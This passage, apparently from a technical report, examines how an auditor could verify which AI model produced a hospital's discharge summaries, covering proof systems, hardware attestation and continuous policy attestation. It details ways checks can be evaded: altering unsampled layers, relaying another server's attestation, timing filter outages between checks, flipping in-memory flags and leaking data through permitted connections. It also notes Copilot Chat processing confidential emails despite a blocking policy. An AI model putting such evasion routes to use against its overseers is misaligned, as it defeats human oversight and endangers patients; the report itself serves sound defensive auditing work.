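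| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | The whole calculation, in integers, for every token of the answer |
| TensorCommitments, February 2026 | 13 billion | 0.1 seconds for one inference | 0.01 seconds | Sampled values in some layers, within a tolerance |
| FlashProve-Next, November 2026 | 0.6 billion | 570 seconds for one reply | 11 seconds | Sampled calculations and tokens, within a tolerance |

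The researchers used different chips and lengths of text, so the times are only roughly comparable.

The systems that prove the whole calculation need exact arithmetic, so they replace the floating-point model with an integer version that is not quite the same model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the 16-bit original on the likeliest next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every position. The hospital therefore couldn't count on attaching a strict proof to a summary it had already produced with the floating-point model.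 It would have to run the integer version on the wards, and the safety committee would have to approve that version separately.

If the committee did approve it, Sable would fit this audit well. Its proofs do not hide the weights, but the hospital's weights are already public, and the auditor can calculate the commitment from the developer's files. A proof covers the random token choices and where the reply stopped. Solberg estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that length, proofs for all 3,100 of March's summaries would cost about $200, take one chip about 80 hours and fill about 400 gigabytes, so the hospital could prove every summary instead of a sample. Long patient records would cost more, and a text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds to prove.

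FlashProve hides the weights, so companies with closed models can use it too. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve is far faster, but it still needs 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and it handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for many patient records. Solberg notes that FlashProve's default check covers only the last token, while an optional check covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser rule. A reply that someone cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

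If the weights are hidden, an operator could also commit to a "hollow" model and produce valid proofs of its outputs. Song cites research on these models, which have a large public architecture but hidden weights that make little use of it. A proof is therefore useful only if the relying party knows that the commitment is to the approved model.

### Proving a sample of the calculation

With TensorCommitments, the operator commits to the activations of every layer, and the verifier then chooses values from some of the layers. The operator reveals those values and their inputs, and the verifier recalculates the values from the inputs and the published weights. This adds 0.97% to the operator's time, and verification takes 0.12% as long as the inference. The method caught 96% of attacks in Baser and colleagues' tests, but they state that it does not prove the full inference correct.

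Their guarantee is the audit formula applied inside a single output. If the verifier chooses an altered layer with probability *q*, a share *ρ* of that layer's values are wrong, and the verifier checks *k* values, the chance of accepting the output is at most

1 − *q*[1 − (1 − *ρ*)^*k*],

plus a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. With *q* = 50%, *ρ* = 1% and *k* = 300, that is about 52%. A change inside the tolerance, or in a layer that the verifier never chooses, can escape completely.

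The choice of layers therefore matters. In one test, the verifier always checked the layers that affect the output most, and an attacker who knew this altered only the others. Every attack escaped detection, but only 4% changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 20% of attacks escaped detection, and 11% of all attacks both escaped and changed the output. The method also depends on a one-time setup that creates secret numbers. If someone keeps those numbers, the commitments no longer bind the operator.

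FlashProve-Next is for operators who want to keep their weights secret and keep using ordinary floating-point software. The operator commits in advance to the weights, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. After each reply, it commits to the inputs and outputs of every step of the calculation. It then proves, for a random sample of steps, that each output is close enough to a fresh calculation from the recorded inputs. The tolerance comes from published limits on the rounding of each operation. Rounding errors don't build up across steps because each check uses the recorded inputs for that step. Song found no false rejections in 3.8 million checks across five models.

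A valid proof shows, except with a tiny probability, that the operator holds a record of a calculation that used the committed configuration and produced this reply. It also shows that the share of faulty computation and the share of wrongly chosen tokens are each below a public limit, which is 50% by default. As Song acknowledges, an operator could therefore skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

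This many samples are needed because the operator can try again. In the standard version, a hash of the operator's own commitments decides which steps to check, so the operator can change something trivial to get a new selection. The 315 samples consist of 105 of each of three kinds. If half the items of one kind are bad, 105 samples miss them all with probability 2^−105. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, so the chance that any of them escapes detection is about 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41. Fewer samples are enough if an outsider supplies the random number after the operator has committed. Song's 570-second proof used 153 samples and allowed for 2^30 attempts, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error.

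That proof took about 103 times as long as writing the reply, and for a very small model. Song has also run the system on a model with 4 billion weights, but with only six samples. A full proof for a closed model with 30 billion weights or more remains future work. For now, Song suggests committing to every reply and proving about 1% of them, chosen at random. For the hospital, that would mean proving 31 summaries. If a tenth of all the summaries were bad, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one bad summary, but if one in a hundred were bad, the chance would be only 27%. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with sampling to reduce computation.

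### What a dishonest operator could hide inside the tolerance

Song measured several ways to save computation without triggering the checks. In one test, the operator skipped every second layer of a model and reported zeros as the inputs to the skipped calculations. Zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so those calculations looked correct. This saved 38% of the computation, but the original accounting counted only 0.011% as faulty. Song changed the rules so that a fault also counts against the calculations that depend on it, and the share rose to 98.7%. A more elaborate version, which blanks out the earlier text in the upper layers, could still escape detection. Song estimates that it would save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt and treats it as outside the guarantee.

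On long texts, an operator could save computation in a subtler way, by ignoring the least important words. A model gives each earlier word some weight when it chooses the next one, and most of those weights are tiny, so ignoring the least important words could change the result by less than ordinary rounding does. With perfect knowledge of which words to ignore, the operator could save 12% to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52% to 55% at 32,768. If the operator also has to record one extra number at each attention step, the saving on the longest texts falls to between 33% and 37%. A real operator would have to guess which words to ignore and might save less.

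The most dangerous change for a patient may be one that saves no computation. Suppose someone changes a single dose in an 800-token summary after the model has written it. One wrong token in 800 is far below any of Song's limits, and a random sample of 105 tokens would include it only about one time in eight. Song says FlashProve-Next does not aim to prevent such small tampering. A strict proof of every token, such as Sable's, should fail for the altered summary and so reveal the change.

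### Missing proofs and false inputs

A proof covers only the output it comes with. The hospital could supply valid proofs for the summaries written during the day and none for those an altered copy of the model wrote at night. To notice the gap, the auditor needs a separate count, such as the number of summaries in the patients' files. That count would still miss any run that left nothing in the files, such as when someone used the model to search records out of curiosity.

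The proof also doesn't check whether the model's input was accurate. If someone deleted an allergy from a patient's record before the agent read it, the approved model could produce a dangerous summary with a valid proof. FlashProve-Next makes the operator commit to a tool's result before anyone chooses what to check, which stops the operator from swapping the result later, but Song's scope excludes whether the result was true. The proof can tie a summary to the text that entered the model, but it can't show which other files the agent opened or whether a separate content filter screened the draft.

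A proof also does not show where the model ran. Song describes the statement being proved as a claim to possess a valid record of the calculation, not a claim about which chip performed it. The hospital could have sent the patient records to a rented data centre, run the approved model there, and obtained a proof that passes every check.

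## Hardware-signed reports of which software and model were loaded

In remote attestation, the hospital runs its ordinary model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the processor signs a report of the software it loaded there. The hospital avoids having to use an integer version of the model and far more computation, both of which the strictest cryptographic proofs would require. But the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer and anyone who can open the server's case.

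### One attestation from start to finish

IETF's *RFC 9334*, the RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, defines the roles. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks that evidence against a set of rules and produces attestation results. A relying party uses the results to decide whether to trust the attester. At the hospital, the attester would be the confidential virtual machine that runs the model, the verifier would be a program on the auditor's laptop, and the relying party would be the auditor. A computer, such as the hospital's records system, can also be a relying party.

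Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the procedure for AMD's server processors. In outline, it works like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip measures (hashes) each block of memory that it loads.
2. The verifier sends a nonce.
3. The virtual machine puts the nonce into a 64-byte field reserved for its own data and asks the security processor for a report.
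4. The security processor fills in the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
5. The verifier checks the chain of certificates. AMD's root key vouches for a key for the processor family, which vouches for the key of this particular chip.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with a reference value, meaning the measurement that the approved software should produce. It also checks that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough.
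7. If everything matches, the relying party releases a decryption key or sends its request.

The measurement is a chain of hashes. If *d* is the measurement so far and the next block has contents *c*, the new measurement is

*d*′ = H(*d*, H(*c*), address, type, permissions),

where H is the hash function. Each value depends on all the earlier ones. Changing one byte therefore changes the final measurement, and so does loading the same blocks in a different order or at different addresses.

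To get the reference value, the verifier runs the same calculation on the approved software. This works only if everyone who builds that software from its source code gets exactly the same bytes. A different date stamp inside one file is enough to make the values differ. The comparison is essential because a valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, and a hospital that ran the wrong software on a genuine chip would also get a valid signature.

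The chip can make this comparison itself. Someone signs a statement of the expected measurement in advance, and the chip will not start a virtual machine whose measurement does not match. If the hospital's clinical safety committee signed the statement, later reports would contain a hash of the committee's key, so the auditor could check for the committee's approval without knowing the measurement of every approved version.

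The measurement typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the starting settings, but not files that the virtual machine opens later, including the model's weights, or anything that changes while the software runs. Some systems therefore repeat their checks after start-up. A report made in April describes the machine as it started for that session. To cover March, someone outside the hospital would have had to send nonces during March and keep the replies.

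### A separate report for each GPU

Most of a language model's arithmetic runs on GPUs, the AI chips in the server. A GPU has its own memory and firmware, which the main processor's report does not cover, so an operator could pair an approved virtual machine with a GPU whose protections were off. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, recommends a second report, signed with a key in the GPU. This report gives the GPU's hardware model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its confidential mode is on.

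The verifier links the two reports by deriving both nonces from the same inputs. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce *n*, and the virtual machine's encrypted connection uses the public key *K*. The processor's report could contain H(*K*, *n*) and the GPU's report H("GPU", *K*, *n*). The verifier knows *K* and *n*, so it can calculate both values and reject a GPU report made on another occasion or for another connection. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and it fails verification if any of them fails.

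The work also has to reach the GPU that signed the report. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys before any work begins. They use those keys for everything they later send each other, so the operator cannot substitute another GPU unnoticed halfway through.

### How the weights enter the report

The approved software could hash the weight files as it loads them and add the result to the report. However, Spina and colleagues note that weight files can exceed 100 GB and consider the delay from hashing them at start-up unacceptable. They recommend authenticated encryption, which encrypts the weights and stores them with a short tag calculated from the contents and the key. If anyone without the key changes a byte, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The server has to decrypt the files anyway,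 so the check adds little time. Spina and colleagues advise recording the resulting digest as evidence.

They regard this as equivalent to hashing, but that depends on who holds the key, because anyone with it can encrypt a different model and produce a valid tag. If the hospital's administrators had the key, they could encrypt the copy that someone retrained in February, and that copy would decrypt without an error. The auditor would therefore still want to compare the recorded digest with one from the developer, or have someone outside the hospital encrypt the approved files.

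PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues published in January 2026, hashes the weights directly. For a single answer, its software inside the virtual machine hashes the model, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the prompt and the answer. It adds these hashes, the verifier's challenge and the GPU's evidence to the processor's report. An auditor who trusts the hardware and recognises the measurements can conclude that this model produced this answer from this prompt. If someone later changed a dose in a discharge summary, the summary's hash would no longer match the one in the report.

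The researchers tested the system on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The table gives their times for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that takes up 15 GB. Both columns show times for a machine already running inside a TEE.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer test | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
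| Quantisation | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, training data in memory | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, training data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes |

Most of the extra time in the first three rows comes from hashing the model, which takes about 27 seconds no matter how many answers follow. At the same speed, hashing 100 GB of weights would take about three minutes. That is a long delay for one answer, but it matters little if the server then runs all day. The hospital would do best to hash the weights once, keep them in protected memory, and reuse the hash for each summary.

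Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and PAL\*M can attest to that too. The report then ties the new model to the old one, the training settings and the training data. Training programs often read records from disk in random order, so an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result each time. PAL\*M instead hashes each record together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results:

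H(record 1, 1) × H(record 2, 2) × … × H(record *n*, *n*), calculated modulo a large prime.

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, but the product changes if the operator supplies the wrong record for a position. PAL\*M would help if the committee approved a version the hospital had retrained on its own letters, because the auditor could trace that version back to the developer's release. Someone who retrained the model in secret would not use PAL\*M, and the auditor would have to notice the unfamiliar model hash.

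Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving security properties. Under their assumptions, which exclude physical attacks, an attacker who controls the host machine's software cannot forge or replay a report without the verifier noticing.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of the TEE itself by running the same workloads on the same machine with the protection on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, though they note that NVIDIA also reports a low single-digit overhead.

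| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with software as shipped | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The software makes such a difference because every command to a protected GPU travels through an encrypted channel. Sending one took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 without it. In a small test program, each step of text generation needed about 181 commands. Protection made the step 2.4 times as long when the program sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it recorded them in advance and sent them as one bundle.

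The GPUs also encrypt what they send to each other. The resulting slowdown depends on how much of their time they spend exchanging data, and it accounts for all of the performance loss in training. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long the virtual machine takes to start or to produce an attestation.

Even a 39% loss would matter little to a hospital that drafts 100 summaries a day, and it is far smaller than the overhead of FlashProve's proofs.

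### Releasing a key only to approved software

A company with a secret model may want customers to run it on their own machines without being able to copy it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published in September 2026, describes a proposed format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software that may use them. The model's builder signs it, and so does a custodian, who runs the server that holds the decryption key. The key reaches the customer's machine as follows:

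1. The key server sends a fresh challenge that works only once.
2. The serving software returns an attestation that includes the challenge and a new public key. If the manifest requires it, the software adds GPU evidence.
3. The key server checks the evidence against the manifest and looks for revocations.
4. The key server encrypts the model's key with the new public key. Someone who had merely passed on another machine's attestation would receive a key they could not read.
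5. The serving software has to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, it must stop serving and erase the key.

A public example program demonstrates part of step 3. It released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it when the measurement changed. It used made-up attestations, with no real weights or TEE, so it tested only the decision rule. The format's reference software also passed 91 of its own checks, but none of these covered the cryptographic verification of GPU reports.

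The manifest is less useful for the hospital's model, because anyone can download the weights without a key. Locking the patient records could work better. A custodian outside the IT department would hold the key to the records and release it only to approved serving software that checks the weights digest before loading a model. The altered copy would then have no records to summarise, unless staff had kept an unlocked set. The committee would also have to review the serving software itself, because an approved program with a function for exporting data can still use it inside the TEE.

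### When another machine answers

In a relay attack, the auditor receives a genuine report from a different machine than the one they are using. Suppose the hospital keeps a clean server with the approved software and an altered server with the retrained model. The auditor connects to the altered server, which forwards the nonce to the clean one and returns the clean server's signed report. The signature, nonce and measurement are all correct, but the auditor's prompts go to the retrained model.

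Transport binding prevents an altered server from passing off a clean server's report as its own by tying the report to one connection. Most secure connections use TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The virtual machine creates a TLS key pair before it requests a report, then includes a hash of the public key in the report. The auditor's program checks that the server it is connected to is using that key. The altered server can forward the clean server's report, but it can't complete the connection without the matching private key.

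Spina and colleagues cite formal proofs that certain methods of sending the report during TLS's opening exchange remain open to relaying, whereas sending it afterwards is secure. TLS can also resume an earlier connection without a new attestation, which would leave the client relying on old evidence. Spina and colleagues therefore advise operators to limit how long a connection stays resumable or to have the client check again.

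Ordinary load balancers break the binding. A load balancer shares incoming requests among several servers, and the usual kind decrypts each request, reads it to decide where it should go, and encrypts it again for the chosen server. The client's TLS connection therefore ends at the load balancer, and the client sees the load balancer's key instead of the TEE's. Spina and colleagues say that this affects most real deployments. They suggest three ways round it:

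- Use a load balancer that forwards encrypted traffic without reading it. It can no longer choose a server by the content of the request, but many AI services do not need that.
- Set up another encrypted channel between the client and the TEE, inside the TLS connection, and tie the report to that channel's key.
- Attest the load balancer as well. This gives weaker evidence, because the client has to trust the load balancer to work correctly.

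A hospital with one model server may not need a load balancer, but binding protects only the connections on which someone checks it. If only the auditor's laptop checks, the hospital can direct the laptop to a clean server and the wards to an altered one. To prevent this, the wards' software would have to check the report before sending a patient's record. The hospital runs that software too, so the auditor would need evidence that it had made the check.

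### Who else the auditor has to trust

The verifier can receive hardware evidence directly or through a company that checks it first. Spina and colleagues call the end of this path a trust anchor and distinguish three types:

| Type | How the verifier confirms the evidence | Whom the relying party trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A: silicon | Follows certificates straight to the chip maker's root key | The chip maker's keys |
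| B: cloud provider | Relies on a cloud provider's credential or checking service | The chip maker's keys and the cloud provider |
| C: vendor service | Relies on an online service that the chip maker runs | The chip maker, both for its hardware and for its service |

One server can combine different types of evidence. For example, the PAL\*M prototype uses an NVIDIA online service to check the GPU's report, so that part of the evidence is type C, while the processor's report can be traced directly to Intel's root key.

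The MITRE draft does not rank the types, because the best choice depends on whom the relying party has reason to doubt. A hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company may find type B sufficient. The auditor in the basement has reason to doubt the hospital, so the hospital should not run any part of the checking. If its IT department ran the verifier and reported a pass, the auditor would still be taking the hospital's word. The auditor should run the verifier and bring a copy of AMD's root certificate, because, as Asad and colleagues warn, someone who controls the network could substitute a false one.

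### Attacks that make a false report look genuine

Attestation depends on the secrecy of the keys behind it, and researchers have extracted such keys in several ways. TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both disclosed in 2025, require physical access to a running server so that the attacker can attach a device to its memory. They exploit a weakness in how current TEEs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, and that changing this would require new hardware.

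In May 2026 Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, described an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker could falsely claim | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, on recent Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access to the server | On Intel, that approved software is running in a genuine TEE. On AMD, that messages come from an attested virtual machine whose keys the attacker has stolen | Both companies say physical attacks are out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
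| Battering RAM, on older servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server | On Intel, that approved software is running in a genuine TEE | Out of scope |
| The Milan attack, on AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP | Administrator rights and control of the stored firmware | That the machine has any firmware version the attacker chooses, in a report with a valid signature | AMD issued a notice about the first stage and said the second needed no action |

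The physical attacks are especially serious for Intel's systems because those systems keep a report-signing key in main memory. AMD's signing key stays inside the chip, but TEE.fail can still expose the keys of programs in the virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even with AMD's extra memory protection turned on. If an attacker steals the virtual machine's TLS key this way, transport binding no longer shows which machine is answering.

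A separate report from the GPU does not solve the problem. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail attack also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

The vendors' responses are consistent with what they say their products are for. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) refers readers to the published limits of SEV-SNP. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, though these would probably add substantial overhead. When they published in October 2025, there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail in a real attack.

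The Milan attack defeats AMD's protection against stolen signing keys. Each firmware version on a chip has its own key, so a key stolen from an old version should not work for a newer one. But Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which the chip derives all these keys. Anyone who has it can sign reports for any version, so requiring the latest version does not protect a verifier.

As AMD told the researchers, the extraction depends on an earlier flaw that the company had already disclosed. This doesn't help an auditor whose evidence comes from a Milan chip. The auditor can refuse reports from that processor family, which AMD's certificates identify, but the hospital would then have to buy a newer server.

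### When the suspect owns the building

In most clouds, the company that owns the building also runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design is meant to protect against a malicious hypervisor run by this company, but relies on the company not to attack the chips physically. The MITRE draft likewise leaves protection against physical attacks to the provider's security. As with Proof of Cloud, it is usually reasonable to assume that a large cloud company won't carry out such attacks and will guard against them.

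The hospital being audited keeps the server in its own basement and controls who can get to it. It may want to hide what it ran, its engineers can spend a weekend alone with the server, and the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000. The auditor can trust the report only by assuming that the hospital did not tamper with the hardware, but the hospital's honesty is what the audit is meant to check.

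Suppose the approved system always produces a valid report, and a hospital running the altered copy has a 1% chance of producing one too. A valid report would then have a likelihood ratio of 100 and raise the auditor's odds from 9:1 to 900:1. If that chance were 20%, the ratio would be only 5 and the odds would rise to 45:1. These percentages are invented, but 1% seems more suitable for a contractor who works remotely, unless the server has a Milan chip. The 20% figure might suit a hospital with a skilled engineer and a strong motive, though even that hospital might prefer an easier method, such as connecting the wards to another server.

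The auditor can have an inspector open the server and look for a device attached to its memory. But a stolen key still works after the device is removed, at least until a firmware update replaces the key, and on a Milan chip an update does not help. While the key works, the hospital could also sign a report in April that answers a nonce from March, so the auditor should count only reports that reached someone outside the hospital in March.

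Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, is a partial reply to physical attacks. It lets a verifier check which organisation manages a machine:

1. The organisation reads the chip's unique identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. During attestation, the verifier makes the usual checks, then compares the identifier in the chip's evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.
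4. If the organisation sells the machine or suspects an attack, it revokes the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

An attacker who forges a report on a machine at home fails step 3, because the chip maker's certificate ties the stolen signing key to the home machine's identifier. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, while Proof of Cloud needs 300 to 550 milliseconds for the report from its Trusted Platform Module. Intel has a scheme similar to TEE Anchor, but only for its own processors. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, but apparently doesn't offer one to other organisations. TEE Anchor works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware existed.

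TEE Anchor assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the hospital issued the certificates, the auditor could tell that a report came from one of the hospital's chips and not from a server in a contractor's garage. This would help against a dishonest contractor who could not physically reach the hospital's machines, but not if the hospital had attacked its own chip.

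A certificate from someone else would be better evidence. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Registration can require members to see the machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this costly. That is a fair objection for a company that only wants to vouch for its own machines, but the hospital's auditor needs an independent witness.

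The hospital could also move the server to a data centre whose owner has no stake in the audit, and that owner could certify the chip. The hospital's staff would keep their administrator rights over the server but could no longer open its case unobserved.

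## Evidence that safety and security policies stayed active

A hardware-signed report can show that the approved software started inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but not that the safety committee's three conditions on ward access, content filtering and internet access held throughout March. Someone can switch off a filter, for example, without changing the weights or restarting the machine.

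### Four claims about one filter

If the hospital tells the auditor that its content filter was active in March, that statement could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy file existed | A dated copy, or a hash that someone outside the hospital received at the time | No program ever read the file |
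| The filter loaded it | A hash that measured software took while reading the file, inside a signed report | Someone changed or disabled the rules a minute later |
| It was in force at 10:15 on 12 March | A fresh measurement of the running system at that time, signed with a nonce | A draft took a route that avoids the filter |
| The filter applied it to this draft | A record that ties the draft, the policy's hash and the decision together, and evidence that no other route existed | The filter made the wrong decision |

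In January 2026, Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant, summarised some customers' emails labelled confidential, despite a policy they had set up to stop it from processing such emails (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a coding error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. An auditor who read the policy's settings, or tested them on a confidential email in the inbox, would probably have found nothing wrong.

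Even the claim that a policy existed can be vague. The committee's minutes might say that drafts must not contain unsafe advice, but software cannot apply that sentence as written. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance design for companies that use AI, would have companies turn such documents into rules that software can enforce. For each decision, they would record at least the policy's identifier and version, the attributes that the software evaluated, the result, the time, and any exception or approval. The auditor should therefore ask for the filter's actual rules as well as the minutes.

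### Loading a policy and keeping it in force

In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces evidence for both of these claims. Their example is a computer that passes emails from a restricted network to a more open one. One program receives each message, another rewrites it, another filters it, and the last sends it on. Configuration files hold the rules for rewriting and filtering.

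As the computer starts, it hashes its startup software and the operating system's security policies, and records the hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The key that signs the computer's attestations works only while the TPM holds the expected hashes. If someone starts the computer with a different security policy, it cannot sign a valid attestation.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, then blocks any loosening of those policies until the next restart. An intruder who takes over the kernel could still change them, so each attestation checks the kernel again, followed by the policies, programs and configuration files. The kernel comes first because a corrupted one could falsify all the later checks.

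In tests, the system detected or blocked each attempt to replace programs, change the security policy or insert a hostile module into the kernel. An attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which the kernel check took 5.05. Attesting every 15 seconds reduced the number of messages handled in ten minutes by 1.3%. These tests ran on a desktop computer with a simulated TPM.

A skilled intruder could exploit two assumptions in their design: that nobody can corrupt the kernel and repair it during the few seconds an attestation takes, and that the intruder has not designed an attack around these particular checks. The researchers showed that a corrupted kernel can turn off the feature that decides which programs may run. An intruder could then replace a measuring program with a dummy that always reports good results.

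Thomas and colleagues also consider it infeasible to determine whether a machine has always complied. The auditor therefore needs a series of attestations collected during March.

### The MITRE framework's three layers

The draft framework by Spina and colleagues at MITRE and two companies is largely about producing such a series, which they call continuous attestation. It sorts the evidence into three layers:

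- **Platform:** whether the machine is a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware.
- **Image:** whether the approved software, model and settings are what the machine loaded.
- **Runtime:** whether the kernel and the running programs still behave as expected. The recommended default is a check every 60 seconds.

The platform and image layers can only pass or fail, but the runtime layer can also raise an alert. An alert lets an operator who is still refining the rules record unusual behaviour without withdrawing trust from the machine. If any layer fails, the whole machine fails. The framework recommends that a key server then withdraw the software's decryption keys, which would leave the hospital's agent unable to read patient records. An auditor who sees an unbroken run of passes and alerts should ask how many of the alerts would have been failures under the final rules.

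The framework puts the content filter in the image layer. When measured software loads the files that contain the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the filter rules and the safety policies, it hashes them, and a checking program compares the hash with the approved value. If a developer writes the rules into the program itself, the hash of the whole software package covers them. The framework recommends separate files so that a changed rule can be distinguished from other software changes.

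The 60-second default does not apply to this hash, which the framework requires only at loading. If the hospital says that it attests every minute, the auditor could easily assume that it also rehashes the filter's rules every minute. The hospital could choose to repeat the hash, as Thomas and colleagues do with their configuration files.

Someone must also decide which hash to approve. In the framework, the platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring programs, and the operator cannot override them, so a dishonest administrator cannot approve an altered kernel. But the operator sets the values for its own application, so the same administrator might be able to approve a weakened filter. The auditor should get the filter's expected hash from the safety committee.

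If the checking program has the wrong settings, it could sign a pass for a machine that should have failed, so Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the program's settings in the evidence.

### What can happen between two checks

An agent that makes *r* calls a second makes *r* × *T* calls between checks that are *T* seconds apart. If each call opens a patient's record, an agent that makes 20 calls a second could open 20 × 60 = 1,200 records between checks at the default interval of 60 seconds. With an interval of 15 seconds, it could open 300.

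These numbers are maximums. If a rule stops working at a random moment and stays off, the next check comes 30 seconds later on average, after 600 calls. A rule that someone switches off and soon restores is harder to catch. If it goes off at a random time for *d* seconds, and *d* is shorter than the interval *T* between checks, the chance that a regular check falls in that time is *d*/*T*. For a ten-second outage, the chance is one in six, and the agent makes 200 calls meanwhile. Someone who knows the timetable can avoid every regular check. The framework also provides for checks on demand, which an auditor could request at unpredictable times.

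At the hospital, a one-minute gap matters more for some rules than for others. The agent wrote 3,100 summaries in March, or one every 14 minutes on average, so it would write few summaries during any one gap in the filter's protection. But a minute is long enough for a malfunctioning agent to search a large part of the patient database.

### Silence and false reports

An operator could try to hide a failure by cutting off the reports. The framework counters this with a "dead man's switch". If the machine sends no evidence for a set period, the reporting service publishes a failure and trust in the machine ends. The recommended period is two intervals, or 120 seconds by default. An agent making 20 calls a second could make 2,400 calls before the deadline, but the operator could not make a longer gap in the evidence look like a pass.

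The reporting service, which the framework calls the publisher, could itself lie. It might hold back a failure, send an old pass again or alter a result. The framework has several defences:

- The TEE signs its evidence with a key that the publisher does not have, so the publisher cannot forge it.
- Every report carries a number higher than the last, and the relying party rejects any number it has already seen.
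- The relying party treats the machine as untrusted if no signed update arrives in time.
- The results also go into a transparency log, a public record to which people can add entries but from which they cannot secretly remove any.

Spina and colleagues write that a mismatch between the publisher's reports and the log would prove that the publisher had lied. This works only if the publisher cannot block results from reaching the log, since it could otherwise omit the same failure from both. The log would be especially useful to the hospital's auditor, who arrives in April and received no reports in March.

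### Attacks that the framework would miss

The framework's paper acknowledges gaps in what continuous attestation detects. One is an attack that changes only data, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator. A content filter may have a similar flag in memory that turns it on or off. If someone changes that flag, the program and its rule files keep the same hashes, and the kernel looks normal.

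The runtime layer also fails to detect misuse that stays within permitted behaviour. It compares programs with a profile of what they usually do, such as which other programs they start and which machines they contact. If the hospital's agent, which reads patient records all day, opens the record of a patient on the wrong ward, it uses the same program and database connection as for a proper request. Stolen data can leave unnoticed through a permitted connection, for instance in the names of the websites a program looks up, unless the operator inspects those names.

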